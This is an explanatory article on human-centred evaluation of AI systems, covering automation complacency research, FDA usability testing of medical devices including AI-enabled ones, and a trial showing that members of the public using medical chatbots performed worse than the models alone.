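# Human-centred evaluation of AI systems: usability, error recovery and user control as safety properties

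## Why a system's safety depends on the people who use it

Human-centred evaluation of AI systems is the study of how well people and an AI system perform together, whereas most AI testing measures the system by itself. Researchers in this field give doctors wrong suggestions and count how many follow them, time how long drivers take to resume control, analyse usage records and reconstruct accidents. Much of the method comes from human factors (also called ergonomics), a discipline that was applied to cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed.

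An accurate system can still do harm if its users misread its output, stop watching it, cannot undo its mistakes, or cannot take back control in time. Accuracy scores do not measure these problems.

### Usability, use error, recovery and control

*Usability* is how well the intended users can reach their goals with a system, in terms of success, effort and satisfaction, in the setting where they use it. This definition follows *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product. A drug pump can therefore be usable for a trained nurse on a quiet ward and unusable for a relative at three in the morning. Low usability causes harm when people cannot find the setting or understand the reading they need, but high usability does not rule harm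 out, and ISO lists avoidance of harm as a separate outcome. Satisfaction is a particularly poor guide to safety because someone who quickly gets a fluent but wrong answer may be very satisfied with it.

A *use error* is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result neither the user nor the maker intended. ISO prefers the term to "user error" because the older phrase assumes the user is to blame. A mismatch between the person, the interface, the task and the surroundings can cause a use error, and the user may never find out about it. For example, an AI may correctly recommend 5 milligrams of a drug, but the patient is still in danger if the doctor, looking at a crowded screen, orders 50.

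*Error recovery* is noticing that something has gone wrong, working out what, and returning to a safe state before or after harm begins. *User control* is the user's practical ability to see what a system is doing and to refuse, change, stop or take over its action in time. A user *overrides* a system by rejecting or replacing its output or action. Recovery and control prevent harm, but they can also cause it. An undo button that restores only half the lost files gives people false confidence, and a user with full control can override a system that was right.

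Designers of ordinary software have worked with these ideas for a long time. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), the part of the same ISO series on interaction principles, contains recommendations on letting users interrupt a system and on avoiding, tolerating and recovering from use errors. Its scope excludes the specifics of safety-critical systems and of AI features, so it gives the developer of a medical AI only general advice.

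### What a test of the AI alone leaves out

AI developers mostly evaluate a model with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that the model completes without a user. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that relying on benchmarks leaves a "sociotechnical gap" between how safety tests predict a model will perform and how it performs in actual use. Some behaviour appears only over several turns of conversation between a person and a model. Benchmark tasks also differ from the tasks people bring to a model. A benchmark cannot measure effects on the user, such as whether a persuasive answer changes a belief or a decision.

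Testing a model without users can make it look better or worse than it is in use. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with several models and five tasks, in which better performance without a user did not always mean better performance with one. They also note that a model that produces falsehoods on a benchmark may do little damage if its users consistently notice and reject them.

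Their remedy is the "human interaction evaluation", which studies the process of a person using a model, the outcome, or both. It can be a controlled experiment, an analysis of real usage records or a small study in which people talk through what they are doing. These evaluations cost more than a benchmark and are harder to repeat. The participants may also not resemble the eventual users, so a result from paid online participants may not hold for nurses. Ibrahim and colleagues looked at 21 such studies and found that few had targeted a specific population or justified their choice of participants.

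Regulators of medical devices reached a similar view from practice. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers that many use errors "cannot be anticipated until device use is simulated and observed". It is much harder for an engineer to list the ways a tired stranger might misunderstand a display than the ways a component might break.

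### A simple model of harm

A small formula makes the dependence on the user explicit:

harm rate = e × (1 − d × r)

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the chance that the user detects an error, and r is the chance that the user recovers from a detected error. The user therefore catches and repairs a share d × r of the errors, and the rest cause harm.

The numbers below are invented. They describe 10,000 uses of an older AI with an attentive user, and 10,000 uses of an improved AI whose user has largely stopped checking.

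| | Older AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of recovery (r) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Errors the AI makes | 500 | 200 |
| Errors the user notices | 400 | 40 |
| Errors the user repairs | 360 | 36 |
| Errors that end in harm | 140 | 164 |
| Harm rate | 1.4% | 1.64% |

The improved AI makes less than half as many errors, but harm goes up. With e at 2% and r at 0.9, the improved AI would cause less harm than the older AI and its user as long as its own user still noticed more than a third of the errors. If e dropped below 1.4%, it would cause less harm even if its user noticed none of them. If nobody can undo an error, r is zero, so noticing the error doesn't reduce harm and the harm rate equals e.

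The model counts a misspelt name and a fatal overdose as one error each, so a serious application would have to weight errors by severity. It omits the harm that users add by misreading or overriding correct output. It also uses the same d for every error, although plausible errors are harder to spot than absurd ones. Finally, it does not account for when an error is caught, although errors caught early are usually easier to repair.

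Still, more developed accounts use similar factors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for *human oversight*, in which a person is responsible for watching an AI system and correcting or stopping it. In this framework, the effectiveness of oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them and how well the available interventions work. The first two factors together make up d, and the third sets r.

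### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

People have worried for more than forty years that better automation makes its operators worse at monitoring it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out this concern for the process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, and drew further examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based the argument on other people's studies and on knowledge of real plants.

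The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate and may have given little thought to supporting. These tasks are generally to monitor the automation and, when it fails, either take over or call someone who can.

Taking over manual control requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Researchers now call this loss of unaided ability *deskilling*. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an average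 day.

Knowledge fades in the same way. People retrieve it easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Operators also need to know the present state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who is responding to a sudden alarm has had no time to do this, and must act on minimal information or lose time finding out more. Human factors researchers call the whole pattern the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Automation removes a person from the cycle of acting and observing the result, and the person performs worse when they have to take back control.

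Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. So the plant needs automatic alarms, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log is the classic way to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

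A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, so the person monitoring it cannot verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear how much it is worth in assessing them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

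Bainbridge argued that automating a task does not remove the problems of relying on a human operator and can leave harder ones, but did not conclude that automation is a mistake. One of the studies Bainbridge cited found that an autopilot improved control in a busy simulated cockpit, though manual control was better when there was only one thing to control.

### The 1993 monitoring experiment

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested part of this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The team's earlier report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the full design of what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

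Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and balanced the fuel in an aircraft's tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer drifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the drift, lit a red warning and fixed it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press the right key. The researchers had told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that catching its misses was part of the job.

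The experiment compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. For half of the participants, it caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Averaged over time, the two halves had equally reliable automation.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability were detecting more than 80% of the computer's misses, while detection stayed low among those whose automation had constant reliability. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. Reaction times and performance on the two manual tasks were similar in both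 groups, so the varying-reliability group had not detected more misses simply by working more slowly or neglecting the other tasks.

Within the constant-reliability condition, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 87.5% of faults or 56.25%. Predictability mattered, at least over this range, but the experiment does not show that people pay less attention to a more accurate machine. People neglected the gauges when they had something else to do. In the experiment where monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient and that the pattern of reliability had no effect, so boredom was not the whole explanation.

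The experiment was well controlled but small, with about a dozen people in each main group. It also made monitoring easier in one respect, because even the better automation missed two faults every ten minutes, while a real system may go months between failures. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency would also limit performance at a reliability of 99% or more, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

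### Bias, complacency and misplaced reliance

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it has usually worked, as when a pilot has not glanced at the fuel gauge for twenty minutes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over other evidence, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. A radiologist shows this bias by dismissing a shadow on a scan because the software marked the scan as clear. The two overlap, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* traces both to attention. It reports that both tendencies occur in experts and novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

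*Over-reliance* is following a system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. An evaluation has to count both, because a user can avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything, or under-reliance by accepting everything. False alarms are a common cause of under-reliance, and they can far outnumber real ones when a fault is rare. A hypothetical alarm might catch every instance of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 checks, but also go off wrongly in 1% of the other checks. About ten of every eleven alarms would then be false. Operators who start ignoring that alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will miss the real fault when it comes.

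### Can design make monitoring dependable?

Researchers disagree about how to address poor monitoring. Many hold that people monitor badly because the job is badly designed, and that better design can fix this. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that performance depends on how well people and AI complement each other, and insists that humans keep ultimate authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, reports that automation bias persists with AI tools, but that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Designers and employers can change all three, which gives some support to optimism about design.

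*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because overseeing AI agents wears away the abilities the job requires. These agents use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, with little or no instruction between steps. The paper proposes making human cognitive limits a design requirement from the outset and measuring how well overseers perform, though it acknowledges that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examines which problems of oversight work an interface can and cannot address. It reports a three-month study of tutors who switched to a modified interface in the final weeks.

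The opposing position is that a system should be safe even if nobody is paying attention. Bainbridge partly agreed. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she called for a reliable automatic response at whatever cost, and said that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In terms of the formula, this means reducing e, or limiting the damage an error can do, until d hardly matters. However, designers can only guard against failures they foresee, and the operator was there to deal with the rest.

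The 1993 experiment supports the case for better design less strongly than it first seems to. Making the automation's reliability fluctuate greatly improved detection, but few people would want that in an aircraft. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Even a person monitoring the automation who catches 80% of its misses lets one in five through, which is a strong reason not to rely on monitoring as the main protection where a missed error can kill someone within seconds. The same detection rate could be well worth having when errors develop slowly and people can reverse them, and there is also more time for better design to help.

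## Medical devices: user testing as a condition of approval

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient's body at a rate that someone has typed in. The fluid may be a painkiller, insulin, chemotherapy or liquid food, and the person typing may be a nurse or a patient at home. Pumps can deliver very small volumes more precisely than a person can by hand, which reduces medication errors, but they deliver a mistyped dose with the same precision.

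The FDA decides whether medical devices can go on sale in the United States. According to its *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) counts more than 500 deaths among them. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in the same period, and 14 of those recalls were in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. An adverse event report does not prove that the pump was at fault, and the white paper does not give the number of events that involved a use error. The total also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or reported.

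In one pump, a software fault called "key bounce" sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, which could turn 10 into 100. Other reports described screens that left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse entered 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms) and the pump expected kilograms, any weight-based dose would be 2.2 times too large. Although key bounce is a device failure and the unit mix-up is a use error, in both cases the nurse needs a display that makes the wrong number obvious before the infusion starts.

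The FDA concluded that poor design and engineering had caused many of the reported events, either directly or by contributing to users' mistakes. The problems occurred across manufacturers, pump types and settings, and dealing with them case by case had not worked. Repairs could also be slow. MD+DI, a trade publication, reported that in April 2010 the manufacturer Baxter proposed to begin its latest corrections to one group of faulty pumps in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA rejected that schedule.

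That spring the agency acted against infusion pumps. Its device director, Jeffrey Shuren, called this the first time it had exercised its authority across an entire class of devices, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). The FDA asked manufacturers for more information about their designs and for tests suited to where people would use the pump, such as a hospital or a home. In 2011 it published draft human factors guidance for medical devices in general, and finalised it in 2016.

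### From a list of tasks to a final test

The FDA's guidance starts with the people who will use the device and the places where they will use it. People using a blood glucose meter, for example, may have eyesight damaged or fingers numbed by diabetes. A device may also be used in a hospital room that is dark, noisy or full of similar machines, or in a shaking ambulance.

The manufacturer then breaks the use of the device into tasks. For a glucose meter, the FDA lists seven, from putting a test strip into the meter to deciding what to do about the reading. For each task, analysts ask what a user could get wrong and what harm could follow. A *critical task* is one that would or could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all. The FDA ranks tasks by the severity of the possible harm because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate. Analysts can start from each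 action and imagine how it might fail, or start from a harm and work back to its causes. They also search complaints and incident databases for problems with similar devices.

Analysts often fail to foresee use errors, so the manufacturer also has to watch people use the device. In a *formative evaluation*, users try a mock-up or prototype while the design is still easy to change. They may explain their thinking as they go. The manufacturer's own employees can take part, although they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it.

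The best response to a problem is to design it out, for example with a connector that does not fit the wrong port. Guards, alerts and interlocks come next. Instructions and training come last because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand.

Finally, the manufacturer runs a *human factors validation test* on the finished design. Participants perform every critical task under realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. The manufacturer's employees can rarely take part, and participants do not think aloud, because users would not do so on a ward. If real users would receive training, participants receive the same training and then wait an hour or several days, so that they forget some of it. Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes an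 error or has difficulty but recovers before any harm occurs. They ask questions afterwards to test knowledge that they cannot observe in action, such as when a device is unsafe to use.

The international counterpart is IEC 62366-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Chen's *IEC 62366 Usability Engineering for Medical Devices* (2026) lists the standard's main elements as an analysis of use-related risks, formative and summative evaluations, and a file documenting the work. "Summative evaluation" corresponds broadly to the FDA's validation test. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's first revision of its guidance, in August 2026, brought its definitions closer to the standard's but did not change its core expectations.

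FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, and a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law. Some manufacturers also don't have to submit test results. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes the guidance that the agency finalized in May 2026. The manufacturer of a new device without critical tasks only has to explain why there are none. If there are critical tasks, the FDA generally expects a full report with a validation test, but the manufacturer can argue against submitting one by citing the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, advises companies to have the results ready anyway because reviewers are likely to ask for them.

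### Why each failure needs an explanation

If two of fifteen nurses give an overdose during testing, the designer cannot tell from the 13% failure rate what to change. The FDA therefore sets no pass mark. It asks the manufacturer to find the part of the interface involved in each serious error and to work out how it misled the user.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The observers cannot tell why. In interviews, the three say the options on the screen confused them, and two others, who did the task correctly, mention the same problem. A simple count would have recorded the three failures but left out the two near misses. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

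The same failure can also have several causes. A user may not respond to an alarm because it is too quiet, because its pitch is too high for that person to hear, or because earlier false alarms have taught the user to ignore it. Making the alarm louder would help with the first cause but not the last.

Interviews do not always reveal why an error happened, since people may not notice their errors or be able to explain them. Some errors remain after any reasonable redesign. In another of the FDA's examples, people testing their blood sugar skip the disinfectant wipe although they have read the warning, and one explanation is "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk because the meter's benefits outweigh it. However, a manufacturer cannot respond to a serious failure by promising better instructions or more training unless it has data showing that they work.

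The FDA also lets manufacturers classify a failure as a "test artifact" if the test itself caused it. A participant might not check an expiry date because the researchers seem unlikely to supply expired parts. The rule is reasonable, but it gives manufacturers an easy way to dismiss bad results. The agency warns that if a manufacturer explains many failures this way, the test may have been too unrealistic and need repeating.

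### What fifteen people can reveal

Suppose that a design flaw affects a share p of users. One participant escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n independent participants all escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them reveals the flaw is therefore:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a flaw that affects one user in ten, fifteen sessions give 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. The chance falls quickly as flaws become rarer:

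| Share of users affected (p) | 5 sessions | 15 sessions | 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

If a device had ten unrelated flaws, each affecting one user in ten, a test with fifteen people would reveal about eight of them on average, and all ten only about 10% of the time.

Even if all fifteen sessions go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of fifteen sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^15, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 0.18. A manufacturer would need 299 sessions without a failure to bring that limit below 1%.

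The FDA bases its minimum of fifteen partly on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience used the same software. Across 100 samples drawn from the results, groups of fifteen found 97% of the known problems on average and at least 90% in the worst sample. Groups of five found 86% on average but only 55% in the worst sample. These figures look much better than those in the table above, but they cover only known problems, and a flaw that affects one user in a thousand would probably not have appeared among 60 people. The FDA calls fifteen a practical minimum and accepts that no formula gives a correct sample size, because people differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem.

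### The System Usability Scale

Many companies also ask participants to fill in the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire that John Brooke developed in the 1980s. Participants rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system was easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that it was unnecessarily complex. Each favourable statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each unfavourable statement contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one earns 3 points on each, for a score of 75.

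That is a good score, since the average across many products is about 68. It is not a percentage of tasks completed, and none of the ten statements is about errors or harm. One statement is that the user felt very confident, so a nurse who confidently enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms raises the score. The FDA warns of the same problem with interviews, where participants who have made several errors may have no complaints because they did not notice them. The scale is useful for comparing how pleasant two designs are to use, but a manufacturer has to watch people perform the critical tasks to learn whether they do so safely.

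### When the device contains AI

A conventional pump should respond in the same way whenever a nurse enters the same settings, but an AI device's output depends on the patient's data, and its accuracy may vary between hospitals, scanners or forms of a disease. Fifteen participants who each see a few typical cases will test the buttons thoroughly but see only a small part of the advice the device can give. A useful test has to include wrong and borderline outputs, because a test with only correct ones cannot measure over-reliance.

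The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, emphasises how users interpret outputs. Users may be unable to check an AI recommendation independently, even with detailed information about the model. The agency expects checking to be harder for users who have little training in interpreting models or must act urgently, and for models that have no evident biological mechanism or change through updates. Under the draft, manufacturers may need to address any risk from misinterpretation, whereas the agency's earlier human factors guidance concentrates on serious harm.

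The draft distinguishes testing the model alone from testing the "human-AI team". For AI that helps clinicians interpret medical images, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the AI. A reader study can show whether the AI makes clinicians more accurate overall, but a human factors test is better suited to finding out why a clinician misread a warning. For complex devices, the FDA suggests that manufacturers might also run a small clinical study of how users interpret the AI's outputs and what they do next.

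A test result may no longer be valid after the model is updated, so the FDA wants manufacturers to identify which version they tested and explain how it differs from the one they release. Even a more accurate version may make mistakes that users have not learned to look out for. Hospitals may also be able to adjust the threshold at which an AI raises an alert, so in its draft the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how users can tell which setting is active. Explanations can help users judge an output, but the FDA warns that poorly designed ones could significantly mislead users, and it asks manufacturers to test explanations too.

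The document is still a draft, marked "Not for Implementation", and will represent the FDA's thinking only when the agency finalises it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to assess and monitor them. The paper considers both how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

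### Software that escapes the device rules

Some AI that advises doctors does not count as a medical device, because in 2016 Congress exempted certain *clinical decision support* software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that exempt software must also let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

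The FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance was stricter about software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options. Under the new guidance, the agency will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

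There is a sensible case for the change, since inventing a second option when only one is suitable would not help a doctor. But a doctor who sees a single recommendation has nothing to compare it with, so more depends on whether the doctor really reviews the reasons behind it. The exemption requires the software to make that review possible, but the manufacturer does not have to show the FDA that busy doctors carry it out.

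### Are the tests too small and artificial?

A simulated test in which fifteen people treat a mannequin may seem weak evidence for approving a device that thousands of hospitals will use. Participants know that someone is watching them and may take more care than they would at work. The FDA warns that people in formative evaluations may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful", and the same could happen in a validation test. It also accepts that results from testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room might not apply in a home. In such cases it recommends testing under conditions of actual use, after simulated tests have shown that the device is reasonably safe.

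The main reply is that validation tests exist to find design flaws, which does not require a precise failure rate. If three people misread the same screen for the same reason, the manufacturer should fix the screen whether the true rate is 5% or 30%. A simulation can also present every participant with a rare emergency without endangering a patient, whereas such an emergency might not occur in a clinical trial for years. A trial is also not necessarily more realistic, because its participants usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

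This argument strongly supports using the tests to find confusing screens and controls. It only weakly supports treating a clean result as proof of safety, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Where one error can kill, a connector that cannot fit the wrong port is much better protection than a test in which fifteen people chose the right one. The tests also cover only the situations their designers think to include, and untested assumptions about users can be fatal, as assumptions about pilots were in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

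AI adds a problem that a larger sample would not solve, because a validation session may end before participants have come to trust the device. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, complacency became apparent only after the first ten minutes. A validation session can show whether a radiologist understands an AI's warning on the first day, but not whether the same radiologist still checks the scan after six months of mostly correct advice. Randomised trials with users can measure whether an AI improves people's decisions, but they too have to last long enough for habits to form.

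## Medical chatbots: accurate alone, less accurate with the public

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a doctor or while deciding whether to see one. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on how urgently to seek care, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned personal symptoms or a condition. Most of these users have no medical training, and usually nobody else sees what they type or how they interpret the reply.

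*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers merged the four lists and counted an answer as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list.

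The 1,298 participants were adults living in the UK. Each worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms had started at home, then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group produced 600 answers.

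The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the three models without any user:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 56.3% |

People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing what to do, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

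Accuracy in identifying conditions fell from 94.9% to 34.5%, but the choice of action matters more for safety, because someone with the wrong diagnosis in mind can still go to hospital. The gap in choosing an action was much smaller, partly because the models were not very good at it themselves. If every user had followed the model's choice, more than four in ten would still have chosen wrongly. The scoring of conditions also favours long lists, since one match is enough, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

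In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues wrote that "people are better off not using chatbots". That is fair for naming conditions but too strong for choosing an action, where the trial found no clear difference. With 600 answers in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points between one chatbot and the control group, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

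### How the right answer got lost

In the conversation records, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average is about 69%, some 26 points lower than when the models read the whole scenario. The share of users who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower. So information was lost in both directions, with slightly more lost from the chatbot to the user.

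To find out why the chatbots did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those users added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask about such details because people leave them out when they do not know which ones matter.

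Two participants with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden onset is a warning sign of a bleed, so it was reasonable for that detail to change the advice, although the researchers present the difference as inconsistency. The chatbot's more serious fault was reassuring the first user without asking how the headache had started.

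A chatbot's error rate, e in the earlier formula for harm, depends on what the user types as well as on the AI itself. A developer who measures e with complete, well-written descriptions will get a figure that is too low for ordinary use.

The chatbots made many mistakes unrelated to missing symptoms. In one conversation, the chatbot focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. In another, it recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

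Users often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when a chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Users relied on the chatbots too much when they accepted wrong suggestions and too little when they left out correct ones. Some had little to go on except the chatbot's tone, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled errors well, such as a participant who redirected the conversation after Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

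An earlier German experiment isolated how users respond to advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people how urgently they would seek care for symptoms that real patients had described. The participants then saw a ready-made reply from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and answered again. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so participants could not leave anything out.

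Accuracy barely changed among participants who saw ChatGPT's reply, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's. People can therefore benefit from automated advice, but a complete description of the symptoms does not guarantee this. In interviews for the same study, some users found the amount of information overwhelming. The experiment does not show whether Ada helped more because its advice was clearer or because it was more often right.

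### Would exam questions or simulated patients have revealed the problem?

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection, about the conditions in their scenarios. They compared each model's score on these questions with the results of the people who had used that model. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons, which covered ten scenarios, three models and both outcomes. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

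Scores on the exam questions were too high, and they also failed to rank the easy and hard cases correctly, since they were largely uncorrelated with users' results. A correct ranking could have made the questions useful despite the high scores. The evidence on ranking is weaker, though, because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions, a single answer moves the score by 17 points, and that much noise could hide a real relationship.

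The researchers then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the human participants did. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

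When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario for the course of action, people scored only two to three points higher, rather than the ten expected if the simulation were a perfect guide. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. These estimates are imprecise, and the researchers added the exam and simulation tests after registering their plan for the human study. They also tried only one simulator with one set of instructions, so the result does not rule out a better one.

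Several groups have since tried to make simulated patients more lifelike. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a simulator whose patients are vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like and when it began. Clinicians found it more realistic than its predecessor. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the simulated users of a medical model reveal private details gradually, following patterns from about 11,000 real conversations. However, a simulator that clinicians find realistic may not predict what people will do. A simulated patient could sound like a worried person but follow advice far more reliably than a real one would.

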